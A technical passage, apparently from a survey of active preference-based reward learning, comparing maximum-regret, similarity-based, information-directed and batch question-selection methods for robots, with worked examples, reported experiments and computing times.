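To test this, the 2020 study used 40 simulated users and 200 guesses at each one's weights. It computed the path error of every guess in the original driving scene and in five others where the second car started in a different position. Path error in the original scene predicted path error in the others well, with a correlation of 0.92. The correlation between weight error and path error in the other scenes was only 0.28. In Extended Driver the figures were 0.80 and 0.27. The car drove optimally in every scene when the weight error was below 0.01, which means the guessed weights pointed within about 11 degrees of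 the true ones. Above 0.01, even a small weight error was a poor guide to how well the car would drive.

In Mobile, neither error predicted anything about routes between other places. Each feature there describes one zone, so a trip that never comes near a zone reveals little about how much the user minds the robot crossing it.

A later study by Wilde and Alonso-Mora had less encouraging results for path error. It used three tasks: a car with a limited turning circle, Driver, and a robot arm serving drinks. They treated random weight vectors as guesses and computed a separate correlation for each simulated user and scene. For Driver, the share of reward earned in one scene had an average correlation of 0.48 with the share earned in another. The average was 0.44 for the turning car and 0.80 for the drinks task. The 2020 study reported one overall correlation for each task, which may partly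 explain why its figure for Driver was so much higher. The later study also drew only positive weights.

Their example of how a guess can fail is a car that trades path length against jerky movement. The user weights the two equally, at (0.5, 0.5), and the guesses (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) both have an alignment of 0.98. On one trip, the first guess loses 0.08 of reward and the second loses 0.52. On another trip, the first loses 0.17 and the second loses nothing. The two guesses lose different amounts of reward despite their equal alignment, and the one that does better on the first trip does worse on the second.

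They also prove that an alignment just short of 1 doesn't limit how much reward is lost, and that near-perfect reward in one scene guarantees nothing about reward in another. The first result matters less if the features are bounded. Under the learned weights, the robot's chosen trajectory scores at least as high as the truly best one, so the loss can't exceed the distance between the learned and true weights multiplied by the distance between the two trajectories' features. The features of any two of the three trajectories on the arc are at most 1.41 apart, so with weights of length 1 and an alignment of 0.99, the loss is at most 0.2. Alignment is therefore a useful guarantee only when the features can't vary widely.

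Accurate prediction is not always enough either. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low worst-case regret. But for any fixed test error, some realistic data distributions allow high regret, because optimising the reward takes the agent into situations that were rare in the data.

Some researchers compare whole reward functions without planning. For a robot that chooses its questions by regret, the simplest remedy is to ask about several scenes and test in others, as Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest for evaluation.

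### The need for a planner, and for people

Computing maximum regret requires an optimal trajectory for every weight vector considered, while information gain can work with any collection of trajectories. In the driving tasks, the optimiser sometimes returned a poor trajectory, so Wilde and colleagues compared each result with a set of trajectories prepared in advance and used a stored one if it was better. If the optimal trajectory for some weights is still missed, the regrets that involve those weights are wrong. And if none of the sampled weight vectors produces a particular optimal trajectory, that trajectory never appears in a question.

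The planning happens in advance, however. The regrets between the 200 vectors don't depend on the answers, so the robot can compute them once and then update only its beliefs. According to the 2021 paper, maximum regret takes less computation per question than information gain because it doesn't sum over possible answers. This advantage shrinks if the robot asks about many scenes, since each scene requires its own set of plans. Bıyık and colleagues include maximum regret as a benchmark in the APReL library and classify it as a method for finding the best behaviour, whereas the library is mainly for learning the reward.

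The 2020 paper tested only simulated people and left a user study to future work. The closest evidence from real users comes from a related framework. In *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning* (Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 2020), people drew traffic rules for a transport robot and then chose between routes. Within 20 questions, the revised rules improved the robot's performance by 14% on average, and nearly everyone accepted at least some alternative routes. But that robot looked for the route with the largest potential gain in performance, not the largest regret. The 2021 paper did include two user studies, with 18 and 14 people, who taught a robot arm to serve a drink. These participants answered random questions and questions chosen by information gain, while maximum regret was tested only in the simulations.

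## The case for learning the reward only as far as its use requires

Maximum regret selection needs a planner that can find the best trajectory for every weight vector, and it assumes that the robot only has to get its best trajectory right. Ellis and colleagues also aim to avoid asking about differences that don't matter, but they let the designer decide which differences matter. The designer supplies a function f that scores how alike two reward functions are for the intended use. The robot then looks for questions whose answers will leave it with plausible weights that are all alike by this measure.

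Critics of information gain have two complaints. Reducing uncertainty about weights that affect only a few trajectories counts as much as reducing it about weights that affect every choice. Information gain also does not account for where the reward will be used. A designer may want to collect answers in a simulator and then run a real robot, or ask people to compare short paragraphs and then apply the reward to scientific articles, which are harder to compare.

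### Comparing two guesses at the weights

Ideally, the robot would maximise the expected similarity between its learned reward and the true one. It doesn't know the true one, so Ellis and colleagues put a second guess in its place. The score of a question Q is the average of f over two weight vectors, w and w′, drawn independently from the belief as it will stand after the answer:

score(Q) = E_q [ E_{w, w′ | q} f(w, w′) ].

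This score is a proxy for the similarity between the learned weights and the person's true weights. If the features and the choice model are right, it equals the similarity a Bayesian robot should expect. If they are wrong, the robot's belief can settle on weights that are similar to one another but not to the person's, and the score will still be high.

The robot again picks its questions greedily. The formula seems to need new samples for every candidate question and every possible answer, but Bayes' rule removes the need:

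1. The average over answers is a sum in which answer q has weight P(q). Within it, the pair (w, w′) has probability P(w | q) × P(w′ | q).
2. By Bayes' rule, P(w | q) = P(w) P(q | w) / P(q), and the same holds for w′. Substituting both puts P(q)² in the denominator.
3. One factor of P(q) cancels against the weight from step 1.

This leaves

score(Q) = Σ_q E_{w, w′}[ P(q | w) P(q | w′) f(w, w′) ] / E_w[ P(q | w) ],

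where every average is over the current belief, so one set of samples serves all the candidate questions. The sum runs over pairs of samples, so 1,000 samples give a million values of f. These don't depend on the question, and the robot can compute them once per step.

The earlier belief is split equally between someone who picks A 90% of the time and someone who picks it 30% of the time. If f is 1 for two identical weight vectors and 0 for two different ones, its average before the question is 0.5, because two draws from the belief match half the time. The formula gives 0.375 for answer A and 0.3125 for answer B, so the question raises the expected score to about 0.69. If the designer instead regards the two people as equivalent, f is always 1. The score is then 1 before and after any question, so the robot has no reason to ask. The question's information gain is 0.296 bits in both cases.

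The choice of f can also change where the robot cuts the arc. In the two-feature example with trajectories A, B and C, let f be 1 when two weight vectors have the same best trajectory and 0 otherwise. If people never err, two random draws from the full arc share a best trajectory 34% of the time. Asking about A and B halves the arc and raises that chance to 62%. Asking about A and C cuts the arc at 33.7°, where the best trajectory changes, and raises the chance to 70%. The second question does better on f even though it gives slightly less information about the weights (0.95 bits instead of 1).

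### Three measures of similarity

Ellis and colleagues tried three versions of f, one of which is based on predicted answers. The designer chooses comparisons that represent the place where the robot will work. For each comparison, the robot finds the trajectory that w′ favours and takes the logarithm of the probability that someone with weights w would pick it. It adds up these logarithms, repeats the calculation with w and w′ swapped, and adds the two totals.

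Under the logistic model, this is closely related to regret. The log-probability of the trajectory that w disfavours is lower than that of the one it favours by the reward gap, |w·ψ| (times β, if the model includes it). So f consists of a term for w alone, a term for w′ alone, and a penalty of |w·ψ| + |w′·ψ| for every comparison on which they disagree. The single-vector terms don't affect the choice of question, because the expected value of any fixed function of w, averaged over the possible answers, is the same after a question as before it. The remaining penalty is the reward lost by following the wrong weights, summed over both directions. This is the previous section's symmetric regret applied to choices between two given trajectories, so it needs no planner.

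The second version is the negative of the EPIC distance, which Gleave and colleagues proposed for comparing reward functions directly. The distance ignores changes to a reward that cannot alter the optimal policy (the best rule for choosing an action in each state), such as multiplying every reward by a positive constant. Computing the distance requires the individual steps of a trajectory, so it can't be used when each trajectory is only a list of features.

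The third choice of f again uses a representative set of trajectories supplied by the designer. For each of the two rewards, the robot computes exp R for every trajectory and divides by the total. The resulting list gives the proportions in which a noisy person with that reward would choose each trajectory if shown the whole set. f is minus the straight-line distance between the two lists. Ellis and colleagues describe this as comparing how the rewards rank trajectories, but the distance also depends on the sizes of the rewards. On the arc, people at 0° and 30° both rank A first, C second and B last, yet their lists are 0.14 apart. A person at 45° prefers C, but their list is only 0.08 from that of the person at 30°.

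### Information gain as a special case

Ellis and colleagues show that their score reduces to information gain if f is log P(w | answers so far, including the new one). This f doesn't depend on w′, so averaging over w′ cancels the denominator. The score becomes the expected value of f under the updated belief, which is minus the expected entropy after the answer. The entropy before the answer is the same for every question, so maximising the score picks the question expected to reduce entropy most.

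They admit to "slightly abusing the notation", since this f changes with the answer. If f were a fixed function of w alone, every question would get the same score. Information gain therefore fits the formula without measuring how similar two rewards are.

### Three tests of transfer to a new domain

In the experiments, the questions came from one domain and the learned reward was evaluated in another. A program answered the questions, with noise tuned so that about 95% of its answers matched the true reward.

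In the synthetic test, each trajectory was a list of 15 random features, drawn from a standard normal distribution in the source domain. In the target domain, ten features were almost exactly −1 or +1 and the other five were unchanged. Over 50 random weight vectors, the predicted-answers and choice-proportions versions both clearly beat information gain on both measures, and each did best on its own measure.

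The shift in this test is mild, because a feature that is −1 or +1 with equal chance still has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, as in the source. Some of the advantage may therefore come from scoring predictions instead of weights, not from knowing the target. A control in which the target matched the source would separate the two explanations, but the test didn't include one.

The second test was in Assistive Gym, a simulator for robots that help people. A robot arm feeding a patient had to learn where to hold the spoon. The reward was minus the distance from the arm's end to a goal position, so the unknowns were the goal's coordinates rather than the weights of a linear reward. The questions showed a Sawyer arm, which the researchers had access to, but the reward was meant for a Jaco arm. Averaged over 100 runs, all three versions of f beat information gain on all three measures.

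The third test used Reddit comments in place of trajectories. Each comment's features were five outputs of sentiment models (such as irony and offensiveness), five readability scores and its relevance to the original post. The questions compared comments under the same post in r/askvet, a forum for questions to veterinarians, and the target was r/askphilosophy. The preferences were simulated from 50 random weight vectors, each representing a different view of good writing. Both versions of f that could be used here beat information gain on both measures.

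On Reddit, however, the predicted-answers version also beat the choice-proportions version on the measure the latter is designed to optimise, though not after the first few questions. Ellis and colleagues suggest that this may be because questions are picked greedily, or because some measures suit some domains better. If either is true, optimising the measure you care about is only a rule of thumb, and a designer may have to try several measures.

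### Asking about the difference between two policies

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, still choose questions by information gain, but they seek information about which policy is best rather than about the whole reward. In their example, a robot collecting food for a person has time for only four steps, and two routes could be best. Both pick up the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot has to ask only about the apple and the corn, two questions instead of four.

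The obvious target would be the identity of the optimal policy. Lindner and colleagues reject it because keeping a probability for every possible policy is intractable, and because it doesn't matter which of two nearly equal policies is best. Their method has these steps:

1. Draw several reward functions from the belief and find a good policy for each.
2. Among these candidates, pick the two whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.
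3. Ask the question that gives the most information about that difference.

If the reward is a weighted sum, the difference in step 2 is w·v, where v is the features of one policy minus those of the other. With a Gaussian belief that has covariance Σ, its variance is vᵀΣv. A question with feature difference ψ and noise variance σ² reduces this by

(vᵀΣψ)² / (ψᵀΣψ + σ²).

Suppose there are three independent weights, each with variance 1, and the noise variance is also 1. The two policies differ by v = (1, −1, 0), so the difference in their reward has variance 2. A question with ψ = (0, 0, 3) yields 1.66 bits about the weights but leaves that variance at 2. A question with ψ = (1, −1, 0) yields only 0.79 bits but reduces the variance to 0.67.

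Maximum regret selection has to show the person the two policies, but here the question can be any comparison, or a request to rate a single state. However, the exact version of this method requires a cruder model of the person, in which an answer equals the reward difference plus Gaussian noise.

In the driving simulator, Lindner and colleagues' method found better policies with fewer questions than the alternatives, but its advantage over plain information gain was small. The advantage was much larger when simulated robots had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, with the questions asking for ratings of short clips. After 20 questions, the method's regret was 2.4 for a swimming robot, against 13.3 with information gain, and 2.2 for a four-legged robot, against 17.2. In the swimming task, the learned reward was not more accurate overall, as one would expect if the questions had covered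 only the parts of the reward that affected the policy.

With 1,400 comparisons, a deep-learning version did better on average across a set of standard simulated control tasks, though it did worse than random questions in a few. The method is also slow, because it has to keep finding policies for the candidate rewards. The corridor runs took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the other methods.

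Lindner and colleagues warn that their method aims for a good policy in one environment and might not be best when the reward has to generalise. They suggest targeting a distribution of environments instead, which is close to what Ellis and colleagues do by including target trajectories in f.

### The same split when people demonstrate

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations instead of comparisons, and active versions choose which situations the person demonstrates. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) chose them by expected information gain. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) distinguish between learning the reward itself, which is the goal when studying how mice move through a maze, and learning a policy that performs well, which is the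 goal when building a robot. For the robot, once it's clear that one action is worse than another, the size of the gap no longer matters.

The goal is a robot policy whose regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. In each state, the criterion compares the current action with each alternative and classifies the loss from choosing the current action as zero, tolerably small, or too large. It then selects the demonstration expected to give the most information about these classes.

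The tests used grids of cells with random rewards. On a 10-by-10 grid where every run began in one of two cells, the criterion reached zero regret within 50 single-action demonstrations when it weighted each state by how often the policy visits it. Without that weighting, it did about as well as information gain about the reward, and both had higher regret than the weighted version. On an 8-by-8 grid where runs could begin anywhere, information about the reward and information about regret worked equally well both for learning the reward and for learning to act. The distinction between these two goals therefore seems to matter when the robot will see only part of its world, and to matter little when every state is relevant.

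Bajgar and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the expected number of demonstrations, the first for this setting when the person makes mistakes. The bound is far too loose to plan with, at about 1.5 trillion demonstrations for 100 states, four actions, a discount rate of 0.9 and the accuracy they used on the larger grid.

### What the designer must know in advance

All these methods save questions by not asking about something, so they depend on the designer leaving out the right things. Suppose a designer builds f for a car from comparisons on an empty road. The weight on distance to other cars then has no effect on f, so the robot gains nothing by asking about it. If the car later drives in traffic, it will be nearly as uncertain about that weight as it was at the start, whereas a robot maximizing information gain would have asked about it. The designer can continue with a new f, since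 the belief still covers all the weights, but the person has to answer more questions.

Knowing the target requires only sample trajectories from the target domain, with no human answers about them. If the designer doesn't know where the reward will be used, information gain is a reasonable default. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), all five learning methods tested matched or beat random questions when they used information gain. With each of the other two criteria, disagreement and entropy, at least one method did worse than random. None of the three criteria is tailored to a particular use, so this result doesn't count against a well-chosen f.

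Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, measured some of the harm done by a wrong diagnosis. Their robot arm carries objects near people and starts from demonstrations that taught some features badly. Their method sorts the features into well taught, badly taught and irrelevant. It keeps its belief about the well-taught features, discards its belief about the badly taught ones, and holds the irrelevant weights near zero. Questions chosen for ordinary information gain then concentrate on the badly taught features without extra targeting. In simulation, the rewards learned this way scored 13% higher after five questions than those learned from the uncorrected belief. A method that kept the uncorrected belief and chose questions only for information about the badly taught weights learned more slowly.

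When the robot misclassified a well-taught feature as badly taught, it threw away good information and started out worse until the answers made up for the loss. In a study with 12 people, the corrected belief again led to better rewards after ten questions (p < 0.001). But the robot always received the correct classification, and participants were told which goals to pursue, so the study didn't test misclassification or people's own preferences.

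### When the greedy guarantee applies

Ellis and colleagues give the same 63% guarantee as for volume removal if the average of f over the belief is adaptive submodular and adaptive monotone. Adaptive monotone means that no question is expected to make the score worse. They don't show that any of their three versions of f meets these conditions.

The predicted-answers version can fail the monotone condition. Suppose the car will face one choice, between trajectories A and B, and the person is one of three drivers:

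- the first (probability 1/2) prefers A by 0.1
- the second (1/4) prefers A by 5
- the third (1/4) prefers B by 1.

Before any question, the expected penalty for disagreement between two draws is 1.03. Suppose the robot asks a question that reveals whether the driver is the first one but doesn't separate the other two. Half the time the answer is the first driver, and the penalty falls to zero. Otherwise the belief is split evenly between two drivers who disagree by a total of 6, so the expected penalty is 3. The average rises to 1.5, and the greedy robot therefore chooses to show two identical trajectories, which leaves the penalty at 1.03.

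The penalty rises because the score compares two random draws from the belief, while a real robot would act on its average weights. It would choose A whatever the answer was, so its expected loss would be 0.25 with or without the question.

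## One question at a time or a batch

With each criterion so far, the robot asks a question, hears the answer and then chooses the next question, so every question can use all of the person's earlier answers. However, the person has to wait while the robot computes each new question.

Bıyık and Sadigh proposed choosing questions in batches instead. The robot picks, say, ten questions, asks them all and then updates its belief once, so it needs only one round of computing for all ten. Several people who want the same behaviour can also answer different questions at the same time. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* adds that batches help when the reward model is slow to refit. But the robot can't use the answer to any question in a batch to choose the other nine.

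### What the robot loses by not waiting

When the robot asks one question at a time, it can use each answer to choose the next question so that it exactly halves what remains of the two-feature arc. Ten such questions leave less than a tenth of a degree. Ten questions fixed in advance can divide the arc into at most 11 pieces. If the cuts are evenly spaced, the answers leave about 8 degrees and provide about 3.5 bits instead of 10.

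The loss is smaller when there are more features, because the hyperplanes can then cross one another and form many more regions. Ten hyperplanes through the origin divide a space of four features into at most 260 regions, so the batch can yield at most 8.0 bits. With seven features, the limits are 932 regions and 9.9 bits. Real batches yield less, because the regions are never equally likely. Still, a batch of ten can lose little information when the reward has nearly ten features.

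### Why the ten best questions make a poor batch

The simplest way to choose a batch of ten questions is to take the ten with the best individual scores. A small change to a trajectory hardly changes a question's score, so the other nine are often nearly identical to the best-scoring one.

Suppose the person never makes a mistake. The best question cuts the arc at 45°, and the ten best might all cut it between 44° and 46°. Unless her weights lie in that 2° strip, all ten answers put them on the same side, leaving 44° of possible weights. On average, the ten answers provide about 1.2 bits, only slightly more than the 1 bit from the first answer alone.

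Repeating a question is less wasteful when people make mistakes. Suppose half the belief favours each answer. If people answer correctly 99% of the time, asking the question once gives 0.92 bits and asking it twice gives only 0.98. If they are right 60% of the time, asking it once gives 0.029 bits and asking it twice gives 0.057, almost double. This assumes a person's errors are independent, but someone who sees the same hard question twice will probably repeat her answer.

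Researchers still use this rule despite the redundancy. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) picks the N pairs whose answers individually give the most information about the reward.

### Ten questions from a shortlist of 200

Ideally the robot would score whole batches. For information gain, the score is the expected drop in entropy after all k answers:

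H(w) − E[H(w | I₁, …, I_k)].

Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) score a batch of ten questions by the joint entropy of the answers given the reward weights w. Read literally, this measures only the person's own uncertainty. Since answers are independent given w, the batch score would equal the sum of ten separate scores and would not penalise repetition. But they then say that treating the answers as independent is not valid, so they must mean the robot's uncertainty about all ten answers together.

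Finding the best batch would mean checking every combination, and there are about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 10 questions from 200. Bıyık and Sadigh use shortcuts that need only the individual scores and the feature differences:

1. Before the session, the robot samples 500,000 pairs of trajectories and computes ψ for each. It keeps this pool throughout.
2. In each round, it draws 1,000 weight vectors from its belief and scores all 500,000 questions.
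3. It keeps the 200 with the highest scores.
4. It picks ten of these, asks them and updates its belief. The first batch is random, because the robot knows nothing yet.

They tried four ways of doing the picking.

Greedy selection takes the ten highest scores, with the drawback just described.

Medoid selection groups the 200 ψ vectors into ten clusters by Euclidean distance and picks the medoid of each cluster as a question. The medoid is the member with the smallest average distance to the rest of its cluster. The cluster's mean would not work because there may be no pair of real trajectories that produces it.

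Boundary medoid selection discards every question inside the convex hull of the 200, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. It then clusters the questions left on the surface and asks the ten medoids. These questions lie farther apart on average. They also tend to have larger feature differences, which should make them easier to answer.

Successive elimination finds the two closest questions on the shortlist, drops the one with the lower score, and repeats this until ten remain. Suppose a robot needs two questions from four:

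- ψ = (1, −1), score 0.9
- ψ = (1.1, −1), score 0.8
- ψ = (−1, 2), score 0.7
- ψ = (−1, 2.4), score 0.6

The closest two are (1, −1) and (1.1, −1), so the robot drops (1.1, −1). The next closest are (−1, 2) and (−1, 2.4), so it drops (−1, 2.4). It then asks (1, −1) and (−1, 2), which cut the arc in different places. Greedy selection would have chosen (1, −1) and (1.1, −1).

Questions in a batch can be far apart in straight-line distance and still be redundant. Swapping the two trajectories in a question turns ψ into −ψ, which may be far from ψ but is the same question. The vectors (1, −1) and (5, −5) are also far apart, but they cut the weight space in the same place.

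The shortlist also limits how good the batch can be. If the score favours pairs that people can't tell apart, as volume removal does under the logistic model, the 200 may be mostly such pairs, and no method of spreading out the final ten will help.

### A guarantee that ignores nine questions in ten

Bıyık and Sadigh prove that greedy selection and successive elimination remove at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy after b ln(1/ε) times as many questions, where b is the batch size. The proof has three steps:

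1. The highest-scoring question in the pool is always in the batch. Greedy selection takes it first, and successive elimination drops a question only when a better one is nearby.
2. Asking only that question in each round would be the one-at-a-time algorithm, which has the guarantee for volume removal.
3. In the worst case, the other b − 1 questions remove nothing, so the robot needs b times as many questions in total.

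If the best adaptive strategy uses ten questions, a robot that asks in batches of ten may need 100 questions to guarantee 63% of that strategy's volume removal and about 230 to guarantee 90%. A batch that repeats the same question ten times would satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't help rank the methods. It covers greedy selection but not the two medoid methods, which can discard the best question, yet greedy selection performed worst in the experiments.

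### Scoring a batch by a determinant

Bıyık and Sadigh noticed that successive elimination resembles a random process in which points repel one another. They suggested a related tool, the determinantal point process, which is a probability distribution over subsets that favours varied ones. *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (Bıyık, Anari and colleagues, 2019) developed the idea, and the 2024 journal paper made it the main method.

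Each question i has a quality q_i, which is its individual score. Each pair of questions has a similarity

S_ij = exp(−|ψ_i − ψ_j|² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical feature differences and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The robot combines the two in a matrix L with entries

L_ij = q_i^γ × S_ij × q_j^γ,

where γ sets how much quality counts against variety. (The full version has another exponent, α, which has no effect on the algorithm described below.) The probability of a batch is proportional to the determinant of the part of L that belongs to its questions.

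For two questions with quality 1 and similarity S, the determinant is 1 − S². It is 0.0975 when S is 0.95 and 1 when the questions are unrelated, so the unrelated pair is about ten times as likely to be chosen. The determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram formed by two arrows. Each arrow is as long as its question's quality, and the angle between them shrinks as similarity grows. At a similarity of 0.95, the arrows are only 18 degrees apart, so the area is small.

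With γ = 1, higher quality can make up for a candidate's similarity to questions already in the batch. If the batch contains one question, a candidate with similarity 0.95 to it needs 3.2 times the quality of an unrelated candidate to be equally attractive.

The robot wants the most probable batch, which mathematicians call the mode of the distribution. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, so the robot builds an approximation:

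1. It starts with the highest-quality question.
2. It works out the determinant that would result from adding each remaining question, and adds the one that makes it largest.
3. It repeats the second step until it has ten.

The authors also devised a more accurate method. It matched or beat the simple one in 93% of tests with batches of 3 and 97% with batches of 20, but it is too slow for large batches, so they used the simple one in their experiments.

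Bıyık and colleagues claim the same factor-of-b guarantee because their batch starts with the question expected to remove the most volume. The guarantee requires γ to be above zero. When they tuned γ for each task, they chose 0 for the driving simulator, which makes every question's quality equal, so nothing determines which question is picked first. The guarantee therefore does not cover that experiment, one of their four. They found that γ had only a slight effect, probably because all 200 shortlisted questions already had high scores.

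### Building a batch from imagined answers

A more direct approach builds the batch one question at a time, scoring the information that all its questions provide together. At each step, *BatchBALD* (2019), a method from deep learning, adds the item that would reveal the most beyond the items already in the batch, whose labels are still unknown. The finished batch provides at least 63% as much information as the best possible batch. *Asking Easy Questions* claimed a similar guarantee for questions asked one at a time. That guarantee does hold for batches, because all the questions in a batch are chosen before any are answered.

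Ten comparisons have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of answers. For 200 candidates and 1,000 sampled weight vectors, the last step takes about 200 million multiplications, fewer than the 500 million evaluations needed to score the pool once. Accuracy is the harder problem, because 1,000 samples are too few to estimate 1,024 probabilities well. Hu and Mussmann (2025) point out in *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the batch size.

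Their alternative is to simulate the answers. For robot questions, the method would draw several complete sets of answers from the current belief and keep a separate copy of the belief for each set. It would choose the next question that is most useful on average across the copies, then update each copy with its own simulated answer. Selection takes longer by a factor of the batch size times the number of copies, perhaps a hundred, though the copies can run in parallel. Hu and Mussmann tested the method on 11 classification datasets, where it did better than the other Bayesian ways of forming a batch. A version that needs less computation, because it simulates only the most likely label for each item, did worse.

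Joint scoring can still select similar questions. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) shows *BatchBALD* choosing near-duplicates where labels are noisy, and treats this as a fault. But the calculation for people who are right 60% of the time suggests that this repetition is partly justified if their errors really are independent.

### How many questions each method needs

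Bıyık and Sadigh's clearest comparison of the four 2018 methods used the artificial system described earlier, the only one of their tasks in which the simulated people made mistakes. Successive elimination did best, followed by boundary medoids, medoids and greedy selection. All three alternatives beat greedy selection (p < 0.05), and successive elimination beat medoids, but the other differences were less certain (p < 0.13). The tests pooled ten runs at nine different numbers of questions, and measurements from the same run are not independent, so the p-values are probably too small. Successive elimination was better in two of the five more realistic tasks, and the methods were hard to tell apart in the other three.

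The 2019 paper tested the determinant method with 100 random reward functions in each of four tasks, and used another 100 to tune γ. After 30 questions, the method had a significantly higher alignment score than all four earlier methods in every task except the artificial system, where it tied with successive elimination.

*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* is the largest comparison of batch methods and recommends the determinant method. It covers five tasks, with 100 reward functions in each and 60 questions per run, or 90 for the moon-landing task. The determinant method had the best alignment over the whole run in four tasks (p < 0.005), and successive elimination had the best in moon landing. Overall, the determinant method ranked first, followed by successive elimination, simulated annealing (a general-purpose search for the best joint batch), boundary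 medoids, medoids and greedy. Simulated annealing had only as much time as the slowest of the other methods, so its third place doesn't show that maximizing a batch's joint information is a poor goal.

The simulated people in the 2019 and 2024 papers never made mistakes, although the learner assumed they might. Because such people answer near-identical questions the same way, variety within a batch is as valuable as it can be. Variety also helped in the 2018 test, which included errors, but none of these papers measured how its value changes with the error rate.

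The 2018 and 2019 batch papers both score questions by volume removal. The journal version cites the failures that *Asking Easy Questions* found in volume removal and uses information gain instead, both to form the shortlist and to set each question's quality. It fixes γ at 1 and sets σ from the batch size and the number of features, so neither needs tuning. It does not give a guarantee for information gain like the one for volume removal.

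### How long people wait

The table gives the average computing time per question, in seconds. The batch figures are the time for ten questions divided by ten, and they vary little between methods.

| Task | One at a time, 2018 | Batch, 2018 | One at a time, 2024 | Batch, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 79 | 5–6 | 36 | 3 |
| Ball tossing | 149 | 4 | 46 | 3 |
| Moon landing | 177 | 4 | 69 | 3 |
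| Swimming robot | 189 | 4 | 146 | 3 |
| Fetch arm | not tested | not tested | too slow to run | 3–4 |

Stanford AI Lab summarises the 2018 figures as a speed-up of 15 to 50 times. This is not quite a direct comparison, because the robot that asked one question at a time composed each question from scratch, while the batch robot chose from its pool. If both had chosen from the pool, the speed-up would have been smaller but still present. In 2024, a batch of ten took about 30 seconds to compute, nearly all of it for sampling weights and scoring the pool, and a robot that asked one question at a time would repeat that work for every question. Those 30 seconds are only slightly less than the 36 seconds it took to compose a driving question, but about a fifth of the 146 seconds it took to compose one for the swimming robot.

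Whether a batch saves the person time depends on how long she takes to answer. Katz and colleagues estimate 15 minutes for 40 questions, or about 22 seconds each. At that rate, 60 driving questions asked in batches take 26 minutes, including 3 minutes of computing. If a robot asked one question at a time and needed only 30, the session would take about 29 minutes, and the person would spend 18 of them waiting.

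This advantage comes from slow computing. A modern graphics processor can easily score 500,000 pairs against 1,000 weight vectors. The robot could also prepare the next question for both possible answers while the person watches the current pair. If the wait fell to 3 seconds, the 30 single questions would take 13 minutes, half as long as the batches. The main reason to use batches would then be that several people can answer in parallel.

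### What people did with the batches

The ten users described earlier are the only people who answered batches in these papers. They were 18 to 53 years old and had never used the simulators. Each answered 150 questions about ball tossing in addition to the driving questions. Bıyık and Sadigh told them to aim for safe and efficient driving, but let them prefer either of two baskets in the tossing task.

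Users' answers in the tossing task produced clearly different rewards. Some users preferred the far basket but considered the near one better than a miss, while three preferred the near one. Others wanted the far basket so much that they preferred overshooting to landing in the near one, because an overshoot was at least an attempt at the far basket. The reward estimates remained uncertain for users who didn't know how to judge a ball that dropped between the baskets. About 100 questions were enough for reasonable results.

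The robot in this study chose its questions by successive elimination with volume removal. The 2024 paper reports the same study, so the combination it recommends, the determinant method with information gain, has been tested only in simulation. No one in the study answered questions one at a time, so the study can't show whether users would accept a longer wait in return for fewer questions.

### Batches that grow

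Larger batches take less computing time per question but need more questions, as the 2024 paper found in the driving task. Early answers change the belief most, so both the 2018 and 2024 papers suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them later, but neither tests this. *Speeding Up BatchBALD* (2023) gives a reason to expect it to work, conjecturing that individual scores become a good substitute for joint ones late in learning, when the answers overlap less. It also estimates the quality of its approximation to decide how large a batch can be.

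Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let the questions themselves decide when a batch is ready. Their reward is also a weighted sum of features, and they track the matrix

V = λI + Σ ψψᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, λ is a constant and the sum runs over the questions. Its determinant grows when questions point in new directions. With λ = 1 and two features, asking ψ = (1, −1) twice gives a determinant of 5, while asking (1, −1) and (1, 1) gives 9. Swapping a question's two trajectories leaves ψψᵀ unchanged, so this measure correctly treats ψ and −ψ as the same question, unlike straight-line distance.

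The algorithm works as follows:

1. It collects pairs of trajectories without asking anyone about them, until asking about all of them would raise the determinant by a chosen factor.
2. From these, it greedily picks the pairs that increase the determinant most, and stops when it has matched the determinant from asking about every pair once.
3. People answer the chosen questions in parallel, and the algorithm re-estimates the weights.

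The number of batches grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, where each round adds one pair. With four features, trajectories whose feature vectors have length at most 1, λ close to 1 and a doubling threshold, the bound is about 32 batches for 1,000 rounds and 45 for 10,000. Waiting for full batches raises the bound on total regret by only a constant factor.

However, the determinant depends only on the questions, not the answers, so choosing questions by it can't aim cuts at the middle of the belief, as halving does. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the algorithm only on balancing a pole on a cart, with simulated preferences. The version that selected its questions earned the highest reward and needed far fewer answers than the versions that asked about every pair.

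## Which weights a set of questions pins down

A set of answers can leave only a small volume of plausible weights and still leave one weight almost unknown. Suppose two weights are uncertain and their plausible values fill a 1 by 0.01 rectangle. Its area is 0.01, the same as that of a 0.1 by 0.1 square. With the square, the robot would know both weights to within 0.1, whereas with the rectangle it knows one to within 0.01 and the other only to within 1.

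Volume removal counts these two regions as equal progress. Information gain does too, because the entropy of a uniform belief is the logarithm of its area. To see which weights the answers determine, we need a measure that depends on direction.

### The information matrix

Take one question with feature difference ψ and write u = w·ψ for the reward gap, so that the chance of answer A is p = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). Let y be 1 if the person picks A and 0 if she picks B. An answer pins down w well if its probability falls quickly as w moves away from the best-fitting value, so the quantity to find is the curvature of the log-probability:

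1. The log-probability of the answer is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p).
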